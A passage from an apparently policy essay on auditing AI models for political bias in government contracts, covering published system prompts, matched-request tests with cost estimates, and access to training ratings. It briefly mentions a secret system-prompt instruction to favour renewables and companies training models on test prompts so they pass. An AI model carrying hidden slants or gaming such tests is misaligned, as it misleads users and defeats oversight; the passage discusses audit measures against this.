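| Test prompts, full answers and grading rules | Whether the company's score for even-handedness is sound | The prompts lose value once companies train on them |

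Publishing the system prompt takes the least effort of these measures, and it would expose the secret instruction to favour renewables. But outsiders also need to know that the published copy is complete, and xAI's public record of Grok's prompts was incomplete. An auditor could make unannounced visits to compare the published text with the one in use, and could withhold from publication the few lines that would help someone make a weapon.

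Matched requests would expose the faulty output check, and they cost little to run. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs require 2,700 answers, which would cost $135 at an assumed 5 cents each, including grading. If three Republicans and three Democrats were also paid $25 an hour to each read the answers to 300 of the pairs, at 10 minutes a pair, that would cost $7,500. Even if these guesses are ten times too low, a company that sells to the federal government can afford the test. Outsiders should keep some of the prompts secret, so that a company can't train its model to pass.

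The ratings are harder to get, although they may be the best evidence of where a slant came from. Companies consider them valuable, and GSA's June draft let vendors withhold trade secrets from the documents they must supply, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A company could protect most of its data by letting independent researchers examine a random sample of political ratings on its premises and publish only the totals.

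A reseller cannot supply any of this unless the developer cooperates, as Vought acknowledged. The duty would therefore work best if it fell on the company that trained the model, and the reseller answered only for its own additions.
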